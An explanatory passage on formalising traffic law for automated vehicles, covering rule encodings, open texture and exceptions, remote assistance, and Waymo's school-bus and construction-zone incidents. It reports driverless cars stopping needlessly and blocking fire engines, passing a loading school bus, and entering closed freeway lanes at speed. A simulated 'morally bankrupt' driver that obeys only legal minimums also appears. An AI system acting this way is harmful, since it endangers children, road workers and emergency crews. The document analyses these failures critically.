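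Codification produced three short formulas. The German rule that an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone behind became "always, if the car is beginning to overtake, it keeps a safe distance to the rear". Most of the paper deals with concretisation. It defines overtaking as beginning when the car's outline first touches the lane divider. German law gives no fixed value for a safe distance, so the team derived one from speeds, braking limits and reaction time, working through five cases for where the rear car would come to rest. They did this in Isabelle, a theorem-proving program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs exposed further cases that they had to add. The finished checker accepts a gap exactly when the two cars cannot collide under the assumed braking.

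The team then tested one simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The car kept the required distance but failed the rule about returning to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". They had encoded this rule as merging exactly when it is safe to merge, and for some moments it was safe but the car was not yet merging. When they dropped the requirement to merge instantly, the car passed. The original formula allowed no delay, but people take "as soon as possible" to allow a little, so a human examiner would hardly have noticed.

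Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll pointed out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that there was no consistent set of machine-readable rules for a whole operating domain. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, published the same year, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues tried to provide one for German motorways. They extracted rules from statutes, the Vienna Convention and court decisions, restated each one precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined the predicates, and then wrote the formulas. They presented nine rules and evaluated the formalised rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

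One of the nine rules is close to a social custom. In a traffic jam, German drivers in the leftmost lane move as far left as they can and everyone else moves right, which opens a lane for emergency vehicles. This rule can be written as a formula, though the formula has to define congestion and check whether the road is wide enough. The rule applies before any ambulance appears. Maierhofer and colleagues also give a good reason why traffic law is vague. Courts have to judge cases with little evidence, so a law full of exact distances would be hard to apply. An automated vehicle records its surroundings and can work with exact numbers.

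In the 2022 paper on intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues formalised five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority from the right, priority signs and left turns. Their stop-sign formula requires that whenever the car is crossing the stop line, it has at some earlier time stood still in front of the line for three seconds. "Still" means no faster than 0.1 metres per second, and "in front of" means within one metre. The researchers set these values as parameters.

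About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two real intersections complied with the stop-sign rule, which is a poor result because most of them never faced a stop sign. Of those that did, some rolled through slowly and others stopped on the line or just beyond it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Such figures are hard to interpret because they count minor failures along with ordinary human offences like rolling through a stop sign. A driver who stops completely for two seconds also fails the test, though few police officers would write a ticket for that.

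The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that nothing blocks the car's view. These simplifications are fair for a first attempt at priority rules, but in the school-bus case they would leave out the bus, the children and the lorry that hides them.

*Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2020) describes a different problem in California's driver handbook, where one word can name several duties. To "yield" usually means slowing down or stopping, but on a steep road too narrow for two cars, the driver facing downhill yields by reversing. Karimi and Duggirala concluded that each context needs its own formalisation, and wrote rules for intersections without signs. In simulation, cars following these rules got through more quickly than under the simulator's default, which let one vehicle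 cross at a time.

### "Must" and "should" in the Highway Code

While the German teams studied a few rules in depth, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Some Highway Code rules needed several Prolog rules, and others needed none, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, which is irrelevant to an automated car.

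The system, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), advises the car but does not drive it. The car sends it lists of beliefs, such as "the light is red", and intentions, such as "approaching a traffic light". RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions all appear in those lists and returns the actions those rules prescribe. It marks each action "must" if the Code gives it legal force and "should" if it is advice. One query about a red light took about a thousandth of a second, so speed is no obstacle.

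The team tested two simulated drivers on three tasks. One followed all the advice and did well. The other, which they named "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" actions. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and turned right across the path of oncoming traffic. The researchers said they would fail it on a driving test, even though its driving was technically legal.

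That verdict depends on a gap in the encoding. In Collenette and colleagues' fog-lamp example, the "must" actions include showing consideration for others and driving with care and attention. A driver that cut across oncoming traffic was surely breaking both requirements. But RoTRA only returns these phrases to the car, which had no definition of consideration. The closest it had were the "should" rules, such as leaving room for oncoming traffic.

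Irvine and colleagues deal with this by classifying phrases as verifiable or unverifiable. Their IF–MUST–UNLESS pattern allows a rule to say that the distance to a junction must be "sufficient" or that it must be more than 10 metres, but only the second can be checked without more information. Their own version of the overtaking rule still requires a "suitable" gap, so a rule can follow the pattern and still be inexact.

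Readable code also makes mistakes easier to spot. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Sartor and Wyner wrote Highway Code junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts to Prolog. Rule 170 of the Code advises drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. In their sample encoding, a vehicle should give way if it is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing or waiting. This omits the turn, so the encoded rule also covers a car that is going straight on. Anyone who can read English can find this small slip, but it might go unnoticed for years in a long temporal-logic formula.

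### Language models as translators

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models for help. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early example from 2024, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, to convert German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. By October 2025 there was enough similar work for a survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). Later work includes *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), which concerns deriving requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic laws, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which converts traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog.

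This kind of translation is most useful for keeping up with changes in the law. The Texas section on passing stationary vehicles at the roadside dates from 2003, and lawmakers have amended it six times since, most recently in 2025. It now covers eight groups of vehicles, including tow trucks, rubbish lorries and the cars of officials issuing parking tickets. A human team would struggle to keep up with such changes across fifty states. A model could redraft the affected formulas overnight, although someone would still have to check that it had not omitted any clauses.

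But translation mostly speeds up codification, which Rizaldi's team had already found to be the easier half. The school-bus formula needed seven predicates and one line. A model might also propose definitions for the predicates, such as two seconds for a flashing lamp. These could well be sensible, but they would be choices that the statute does not make, and the vehicle would still need a way to detect the lamp.

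### Where the truth values come from

Each of these projects needed some way to determine which predicates were true. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) needed one too. It proves that an autopilot is safe on any route if it handles a few basic road situations safely and switches between them correctly.

| Work | What it covers | Source of the truth values |
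|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | German overtaking | Vehicle positions and speeds in a simulated run |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, 2020 | German motorways | Recorded vehicle movements and a lane map |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, 2022 | German intersections | Recorded and simulated movements, with signs and lights stored in the map |
| Karimi and Duggirala | California right of way | The game engine that runs the simulation |
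| Collenette and colleagues | UK Highway Code | The car's own beliefs, which the team assume are reliable |
| Sartor and Wyner | UK junctions | Sensor output, which they assume is trustworthy |
| Bozga and Sifakis | Merging, crossing and following a road | A separate perception module, which they assume has done its job |

This limits what the results prove, though it isn't a fault in the research, since a logician has to start from some set of facts. Explicit encoding captures the structure of the school-bus rule: who has the duty, what begins it, what it requires, what ends it and who is exempt. Three of the seven predicates ("approaching", "held" and "moving") can be computed with ordinary geometry once the software has found the bus, and "exempt" comes mostly from the map. The other three, "loading", "signal" and "waved", depend on interpreting people's actions and lamps. Somebody other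 than the formula's author has to supply them, and how reliably anyone can do so is a separate problem.

On East Oltorf Street, the remote agent's "No" effectively set "signal" to false, which is a release condition in the formula. Given the same answer, a program that applied the Texas rule perfectly would also have driven past the bus, without recording a violation.

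## Why the list of conditions stays incomplete

The one-line school-bus formula gives the right answer for nearly every bus a car will meet, provided its inputs are true. But according to a well-known argument, no formula with a finite list of conditions can be right every time. Rules use general words, such as "school bus" and "lane", which leave some possible cases undecided. Even where the words are clear, a rule has exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance.

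The argument is mostly sound, but it explains fewer failures than it seems to.

### Undecided words

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat until it grows to a gigantic size. People who have used the word "cat" correctly all their lives have no ready answer as to whether it is still a cat, because nothing they learned covers the case.

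Waismann distinguished this incompleteness from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about where it turns into red, and a paint company can fix that with a colour chart. "Gold" is more precise, but chemists could still find a metal that passes every existing test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation. They could add a test to settle that case, but other unforeseen cases could still arise.

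The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core and the doubtful ones the penumbra. He argued that a judge in a doubtful case has to make a choice, because the answer cannot be deduced from the rule's wording. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he traced the problem to lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of circumstances, which means they have not decided what they want in the ones they missed.

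The term "school bus" has many clear cases. But suppose a family buys a retired school bus, lives in it, and leaves the flashing lamps connected. Their teenage daughter comes home from school and climbs aboard while the lamps are on. A judge could spend a morning deciding whether she is a student boarding a school bus, but the software in an approaching car has only a few seconds to set "loading" to true or false.

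The argument needs correcting because, when the meaning of the words leaves a case undecided, there is no right answer yet for the program to miss. The program decides the case anyway and leaves no sign that it was undecided. That might trouble a lawyer, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone in this example, since stopping for the family's bus is a minor inconvenience.

"Lane" has a much larger penumbra, and a car has to apply the word constantly. Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ask "what is a 'lane'?" to show how hard it is to define a car's behaviour in terms that a human would understand. In the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports, where crews recorded their encounters with driverless cars in 2022 and 2023, one officer describes Roanoke Street as a single lane with parked cars on both sides. Vehicles use it in both directions.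 Roanoke Street therefore has no lane if a lane is a strip of road for traffic going one way, but if any strip wide enough for a car counts, drivers there regularly head towards each other in the same lane.

Another fire crew encountered a different version of this problem one night in March 2023 on Geary Street, a one-way street with two traffic lanes. Cars were double-parked on the left, two driverless cars were stopped in the red bus lane on the right, and the fire truck could not safely fit between them.

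Much of this is ordinary vagueness, which engineers can fix by choosing a definition. For example, they can draw the lanes on a map for the software to use. But a mapped lane can differ from the lane human drivers have in mind, such as when snow hides the paint and everyone follows the tyre tracks. Precise rules don't guarantee safety either. Botham and Ellims also assess what could happen when automated cars follow a pair of well-formed rules among human drivers, and they report a "multitude of problems".

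### Exceptions nobody listed

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep out memorials. Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep. The rule is meant to stop the second man, not the first, even though only the first is asleep. Fuller concluded that even in cases that look easy, people need to know a rule's purpose to apply it.

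The school-bus formula has the same weakness. Suppose the bus catches fire while children are boarding, and the driver shouts at the car behind to back up and make room. The formula requires the car to stay put, so reversing would violate it. That result is wrong, even though all the words in the formula are clear.

Having the car reason from the rule's purpose would be the wrong fix, though, because a car stopped for a school bus might then leave as soon as the last child had sat down. Frederick Schauer defended Hart along these lines in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). A rule that sometimes gives a silly answer can still be better than inviting everyone to work out what the rule is for. School buses are a good example because drivers should be least free to rely on their own estimates of danger there.

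Computer scientists also encountered the problem of exceptions, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), he considered what a program would have to know to conclude that someone can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars, and the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to use, and anybody can still think of another.

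McCarthy's remedy was to let the program assume that nothing is wrong unless it has a reason to think otherwise. In later work he did this with a predicate written "ab", for "abnormal". In the school-bus formula it would join the release conditions:

held W (moving ∨ waved ∨ ¬signal ∨ ab)

Separate rules then state what makes "ab" true, such as a fire on the bus or a police officer ordering the car to move. Circumscription, McCarthy's method, treats "ab" as false in every case those rules don't cover. This makes the rule defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but allows exceptions. It also makes the rule usable, because the car can stop for a bus without first ruling out every conceivable emergency. But if the programmers forgot an exception, the car will act as if that exception isn't happening, even when it is.

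In *Mind the gaps* (2020), Simon Burton and colleagues call the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour engineers specify the "semantic gap". It grows as the environment and the system become more complex, and as people hand over more decisions to the machine. For example, Waymo's August 2025 update had the reasonable aim of keeping cars out of the way of buses, but it caused cars to move when they should have waited.

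Adding more cases to the list often works. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something quite different from one on a signpost. There are only three cases here, so a programmer can write a rule for each.

Rare exceptions are harder because a fleet encounters so many of them. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars were driving over four million miles a week. Such a fleet would encounter a once-in-ten-million-mile exception about every two and a half weeks, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it less than once every 800 years. Each added case also requires new code, which can fail in new ways, as the August update did.

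Waymo's recent record around school buses gives some reason to hope that adding conditions can eventually close the gaps in the list. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's current inquiry came after the November 2025 fix, but that the company has told reporters it has received no citations since March 2026. However, a citation depends on someone or something detecting the violation. Koopman notes that the early reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry automated enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing a robotaxi's violation.

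A finite list is possible in principle, because a camera can produce only finitely many images, but it would be far too long to write. A greyscale image with one million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Someone would have to specify the correct action for each one, including cases where the correct action is undecided.

### The question on East Oltorf Street

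In the incident of January 12, 2026, a remote agent answered "No" to the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The words in that question were not the problem, so the incident illustrates this difficulty less well than it first appears to.

The NTSB describes a 2025 Thomas Built school bus with its signals on, in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. The bus was therefore at the centre of Hart's core, and no reading of "school bus" or "active signals" makes "No" the correct reply. There was no unlisted exception either. Nothing was on fire, and no officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had even stopped before any other vehicle did, so it was already doing what the rule required. (Several human drivers then went past the bus, which bears on what drivers treat as normal and not on what the words mean.)

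The failure was in recognition, so neither a longer list of conditions nor a better definition of a school bus would have changed the outcome.

Why the agent said "No" is still unknown. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that this wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off, and the car had no way to tell which. The agent also had to work out which vehicle "this" was. Senator Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, the agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

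The software itself also seems to have trouble with the lamps. Waymo was working with the school district on tests to better understand stop-arm lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline overstates the NTSB's finding. The NTSB had reported the agent's wrong answer, but as of September 2026 it had not determined a probable cause.

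Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has expanded its investigation to include an incident on March 25, 2026, in which a Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, so it may not appear until 2027 or even 2028.

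A school bus signals its state with red lights and a stop arm, which are designed for people to see. If recognition is the weak point, the bus could also report its state electronically. In October 2026, School Bus Fleet described a HAAS Alert product that lets school buses send warnings to approaching vehicles through a transponder or a fleet-tracking connection. Koopman also mentions online apps that show where school buses are. Waymo could have used these to keep its cars away from the buses but, as far as he knew, had not done so.

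A message reading "signals on" would probably have prevented the January violation, because the car could have checked the agent's answer against it. This is a good remedy for one predicate on buses that have the equipment. But a missing message could mean that the bus's signals are off, that its transponder is dead, or that it has no transponder. A car that treats a missing message as "signals off" will eventually drive past a loading bus, so the cameras still have to work. The car also needs them to detect things that don't send messages, such as a strip of caution tape or a parent waving both arms.

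### Asking a person

Remote assistance should help most in situations that a list of conditions covers poorly, because a human who sees an odd row of cones can think about what the road crew was trying to do. Remote agents also have decent tools. Waymo's 2024 account of the service says that an agent can watch live feeds from the car's outside cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and rewind the video. The agent can also indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

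All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous guidance from a remote worker. The office argues that the January incident casts doubt on this. Such a safeguard would be weak because the car requests guidance when its software can't resolve a situation, so it has little basis for rejecting a confident answer.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the car thinks there is a 70% chance that it is looking at a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

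0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3%. Whether the car should now go depends on what each mistake costs. If passing a loading bus is V times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should keep waiting whenever the probability is above 1/(V + 1). With V at 100 the threshold is about 1%, so the car should stay put and ask again. With V at 20 it is about 4.8%, and the car should go. So even a very reliable agent doesn't remove the need to decide how bad a violation is. A second look at the stop arm would help more, provided that the software's errors differ from the agent's.

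Asking a remote advisor also takes time. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials complained that exchanges between cars and remote advisors took too long (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). They also reported that Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the robotaxi business, had both cited errors by remote advisors in a review of sample incidents. The officials also made the hard-to-answer point that an officer directing traffic in the middle of an intersection cannot safely walk off to talk to a call centre about one car.

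Relying on human confirmation works worst when every car requests it at once for the same reason. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars already had the right rule, which is to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests caused a backlog that added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described some cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross, and others that stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

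The company had introduced the confirmation step out of caution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. This was another example of Burton's gap, since the fleet as a whole did something nobody had intended even though each car acted sensibly. Two months later, Waymo had roughly one agent on duty for every 43 cars, which is enough as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo responded to the blackout by sending the cars information about outages so that they could cross "more decisively", which in practice means requesting confirmation less often.

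### Stopping when in doubt

On East Oltorf Street, staying put would have been the right choice because the car was empty and already stopped, and the bus would have left soon. But this case alone doesn't justify a general rule that a car should stop whenever its conditions don't clearly determine what to do.

San Francisco learned what that can cost. At 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022, Engine 12 was heading to a working fire on 17th Street with lights and siren on when it came up behind a stopped garbage truck. The crew would normally have gone round it. But a driverless Cruise car drove up in the opposing lane and stopped exactly alongside the truck, and the engine could not move until the garbage collector came running back. This is one of the incidents in the San Francisco Fire Department's reports, and there are others like it:

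| Date | What the crew reported | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2023 | A Waymo turned across the path of a battalion chief on Palou Avenue and stopped | The car moved after about a minute |
| April 16, 2023 | A Cruise car blocked Engine 5, which was bringing the water supply to a reported fire | The call was a false alarm |
| April 25, 2023 | A Waymo stopped within 10 feet of Truck 11 on Roanoke Street | A remote worker said they understood, the car stayed where it was, and the officer told the truck's driver to back up |

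According to Nicholson and colleagues, the department had about 50 written reports of interference for 2023 by August 7 of that year. Mission Local (2023) counted about 55 a few days later. City officials knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and thought the true number was higher.

These figures overstate the harm done by caution, because the reports also include cars that should have stopped and didn't. In June 2022 a driverless car stopped at fire hoses lying across Anza Street, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. In a report from March 2023, two Cruise cars went through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it for half a block. The crews also don't know why a given car stopped. Its software may have been uncertain, or it may have been waiting for a remote worker or broken.

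Even so, the stalled cars show that "stop when in doubt" also has exceptions. California law forbids stopping in an intersection, on a crosswalk or within 15 feet of a fire station driveway, and drivers must give way to an emergency vehicle that has its lights and siren on. To stop safely, a car therefore has to detect where it is and what is behind it, which adds more conditions to the list. In the earlier arithmetic, a fire engine behind the car makes waiting far more harmful. If that lowers V from 100 to 10, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. The 2.3% doubt that previously justified waiting is then below the threshold, so the car should move.

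The problem has continued since 2023, though the evidence is patchier. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way during a shooting in Austin in early 2026. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions at least six similar cases in which first responders stepped in. Waymo had trained over 25,000 first responders by December 2025, up from 2,500 in August 2023, and it now has a US-based team for coordinating with emergency crews. It also drives far more miles than it did in 2023, so a raw count of incidents would be weak evidence of whether each car has improved. The rate at which cars stop and ask for help would be better evidence, but the companies haven't published it.

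### Laborious, incomplete or useless

"Difficult to encode" can mean three things, and the argument from open texture and exceptions supports only one of them.

Encoding these rules may well be laborious, but the evidence for that comes from people who tried it, not from the incompleteness of the list. German researchers, for example, had to work through case after case to define a safe distance. The amount of work varies a great deal, and the school-bus rule took fairly little.

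The argument does support the claim that a written list stays incomplete, however many engineers work on it. The rules of chess are complete because nothing can happen in the game except moves of the pieces, whereas a street has no such limit on events. Keeping cars to a smaller operating domain removes some of the odd cases, but not all of them, as long as other people use the road. The claim rests on experience rather than proof. McCarthy observed that someone can always think of another requirement for the rowboat, but he didn't prove that this will always be so.

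Encoding rules can still be useful even if the list of conditions is incomplete. Hart thought that rules kept a core of clear cases despite a penumbra of doubtful ones, and human drivers manage with statutes that are just as incomplete. For a yellow bus with its red lights flashing on an undivided Texas road, the written rule gives a definite and correct answer, provided the vehicle has identified the signals correctly.

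## Directions given on the spot in construction zones and by traffic officers

The school-bus statute specifies in advance what a driver must do, but other traffic laws leave that to someone at the roadside. For example, a law that requires drivers to obey a police officer doesn't specify what the officer will ask for. A programmer can encode the duty to obey years ahead, but the car can determine what that duty requires only while driving, from cones, signs or a raised hand.

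In the notation of the school-bus formula, such a rule looks like this:

G( (order(c) ∧ authorised ∧ addressed) → (comply(c) W (withdrawn ∨ replaced)) )

Here c is the content of the direction, such as "stop" or "use the left lane". The formula means that whenever someone with authority gives the car a direction, the car complies until that person withdraws or replaces it. This is correct but almost no help, because the car still has to work out what c is. At a school bus, the car only has to recognise flashing lights or a stop arm, but a person directing traffic might tell it to "turn round in that driveway" or "follow the pickup truck".

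The difficulty would remain even if lawmakers could foresee every kind of exception, because they still could not know where a construction crew will put its cones on a given night.

### A lane closure from first sign to last

The Federal Highway Administration publishes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for road signs, signals and markings. The manual divides a typical work zone into four areas. Suppose a crew is closing the right lane of a freeway with a 65 mph limit.

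Drivers first reach the advance warning area, where signs warn of the road work and then the closed lane. For freeways, the manual's suggested distances are 1,000 feet from the start of the closure back to the nearest sign, 1,500 feet from there back to the second, and 2,640 feet from there back to the farthest. The farthest sign is therefore 5,140 feet before the closure, just under a mile. A driver at the speed limit reaches the cones about 54 seconds after passing it.

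Next comes the transition area, where a slanting row of cones or barrels, called a taper, moves traffic out of the closed lane. For speeds of 45 mph or more, the manual gives its length as

L = W·S

where L is in feet, W is the width of the closed lane in feet and S is the speed in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs a taper of 780 feet.

The activity area contains the workers and their equipment. It often begins with a buffer, an empty stretch where a driver who has missed the cones can still stop before hitting anyone. Crews can use stopping distances as a guide to the buffer's length, and the road designers' formula gives about 644 feet at 65 mph. The last part is the termination area, where traffic returns to its normal lanes, often past a sign reading "End Road Work".

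The spacing of the cones creates a problem for programmers, even though the layout has named parts and a formula. The manual's guidance allows gaps of up to 65 feet in the taper at this speed and up to 130 feet alongside the work, though details vary because California and several other states publish their own editions. A car is about 15 feet long, so it fits through easily, and the crew has deliberately kept the buffer behind the cones empty. A planner that considers only shapes may well rate the closed lane above the open one, which is full of traffic slowing down to merge.

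### Flaggers and police officers

On smaller roads, a flagger often controls the traffic, and the manual specifies the flagger's signals in some detail. To stop drivers, the flagger faces them, extends the arm holding the paddle with its stop face towards them, and raises the free hand above the shoulder with the palm forward. To release them, the flagger shows the slow face and motions them ahead with the free hand. To slow them without stopping them, the flagger shows the slow face and may move the free hand up and down, palm down.

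A flagger using a red flag holds it out to stop traffic but lowers it out of sight before waving drivers on, because the manual forbids using a flag to mean "go". A programmer could turn all of these rules into predicates about the paddle or flag and the flagger's arms. Real flaggers may not always follow the manual, since they get tired, hold coffee and talk to lorry drivers, but it gives the software a standard to compare them with.

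Police officers have more authority than construction-zone flaggers but fewer standardized signals. Section 21462 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, and section 544.004 of the Texas Transportation Code makes a similar exception for signs and signals generally. The Vienna Convention sets out a ranking that is easy to encode, placing an authorised official's instructions above signs, lights, road markings and the ordinary traffic rules.

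Recognising the instruction is harder. The Convention defines a few gestures. An arm raised upright means that all road users must stop, except those who can no longer do so safely. Arms held out horizontally mean that anyone whose path would cross the line of the arms must stop, so the software has to estimate the angle between the officer's arms and the car's direction of travel. China has eight official gestures for its traffic police, but the United States has no comparable national code. American officers point, whistle, shout through the window, or wave a torch in a way that only the driver they are looking at can understand.

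This division between what a programmer can and can't write beforehand applies to each part of the job:

| Part of the rule | What a programmer can write beforehand | What only the scene supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | Stay out of it, except to avoid a collision | Which lane, and where the closure begins and ends |
| Taper | Its usual length and the largest gaps between cones | Where the crew put the cones, and which ones a lorry has since knocked over |
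| Flagger | The standard signals for stop, slow and proceed | Who the flagger is, and which lane the signal is for |
| Officer | The officer's direction outranks the light | What the gesture means, and to whom |
| End of the duty | An end sign, or a signal to proceed | Whether a crew has gone home and left its cones behind |

Most of the law is in the middle column, but most of the work is in the right-hand column. For the same reason, a construction zone is a better test of an automated vehicle than a school bus, which has the same lights and stop arm every morning. A road crew sets up a new arrangement each night.

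### What went wrong in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's recall 26E035 covers six events in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The filing, which NHTSA published, describes the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned", so these closures were scheduled before the cars set out, but the cars still drove past the ramp-closure signs.

Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second fault could occur even if the software had detected that the lane was closed. For example, the penalty for passing too close to a stopped car might outweigh the penalty for crossing a line of cones.

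The second fault is awkward because the idea behind it is sound. A human driver is right to swerve between two cones to avoid a crash, so a rule against entering closed lanes needs that exception. The filing doesn't name the other hazards or give the number of events each cause produced. The Washington Times (2026) quoted one passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together. His account would fit either cause.

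The stated defect is that the cars might enter a construction zone "and drive at speed". A car that has entered a closed lane needs a further rule about how to behave there, which the original rule doesn't contain. Stopping abruptly may be dangerous if a truck is following, but continuing at 65 mph towards workers is worse. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one couple's robotaxi in San Francisco accelerated through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

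In the first version of the recall filing, dated June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave little detail. The amended version of July 2 has more. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Outside the software, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistance do more for a car that had already entered one.

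This list is sensible and addresses both stated causes. Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by June 29.

### Eleven more events

The remedy did not work for long. Filing 26E086, the November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes, lists eight more events between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins quotes the filing's description of a November 6 software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, by the dates in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), three more Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

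| Events in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and began returning on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane events | Updated the software on November 6 |
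| November 9 | Three more cars in lanes closed with cones | Took passenger service off freeways while it works on a remedy |

Waymo tried three times to correct the problem, and more entries followed each time. The corrections may still have helped. At the rate Waymo reported in February, over four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven more than 21 million miles between October 1 and November 6, and eight events in that distance is a low rate. But most of those miles may have been on city streets, and freeway miles without closures don't test the corrections. The most useful figure would be the share of freeway closures that the cars handled correctly, but neither the June filing nor the press accounts of the November filing provide it.

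The events also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three on November 9, possibly because the cars run the same software. If one car fails to recognize a closure from its cones, the next is likely to fail too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes, and some will brake when they see the car ahead among the cones. If several cars did go through the same closure, the fifteen events might reflect only a handful of separate recognition failures, and the company could have used the first car's entry as a warning to keep the others out.

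### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, but the decision did not become public until November 17. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

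The DMV cited two recent incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

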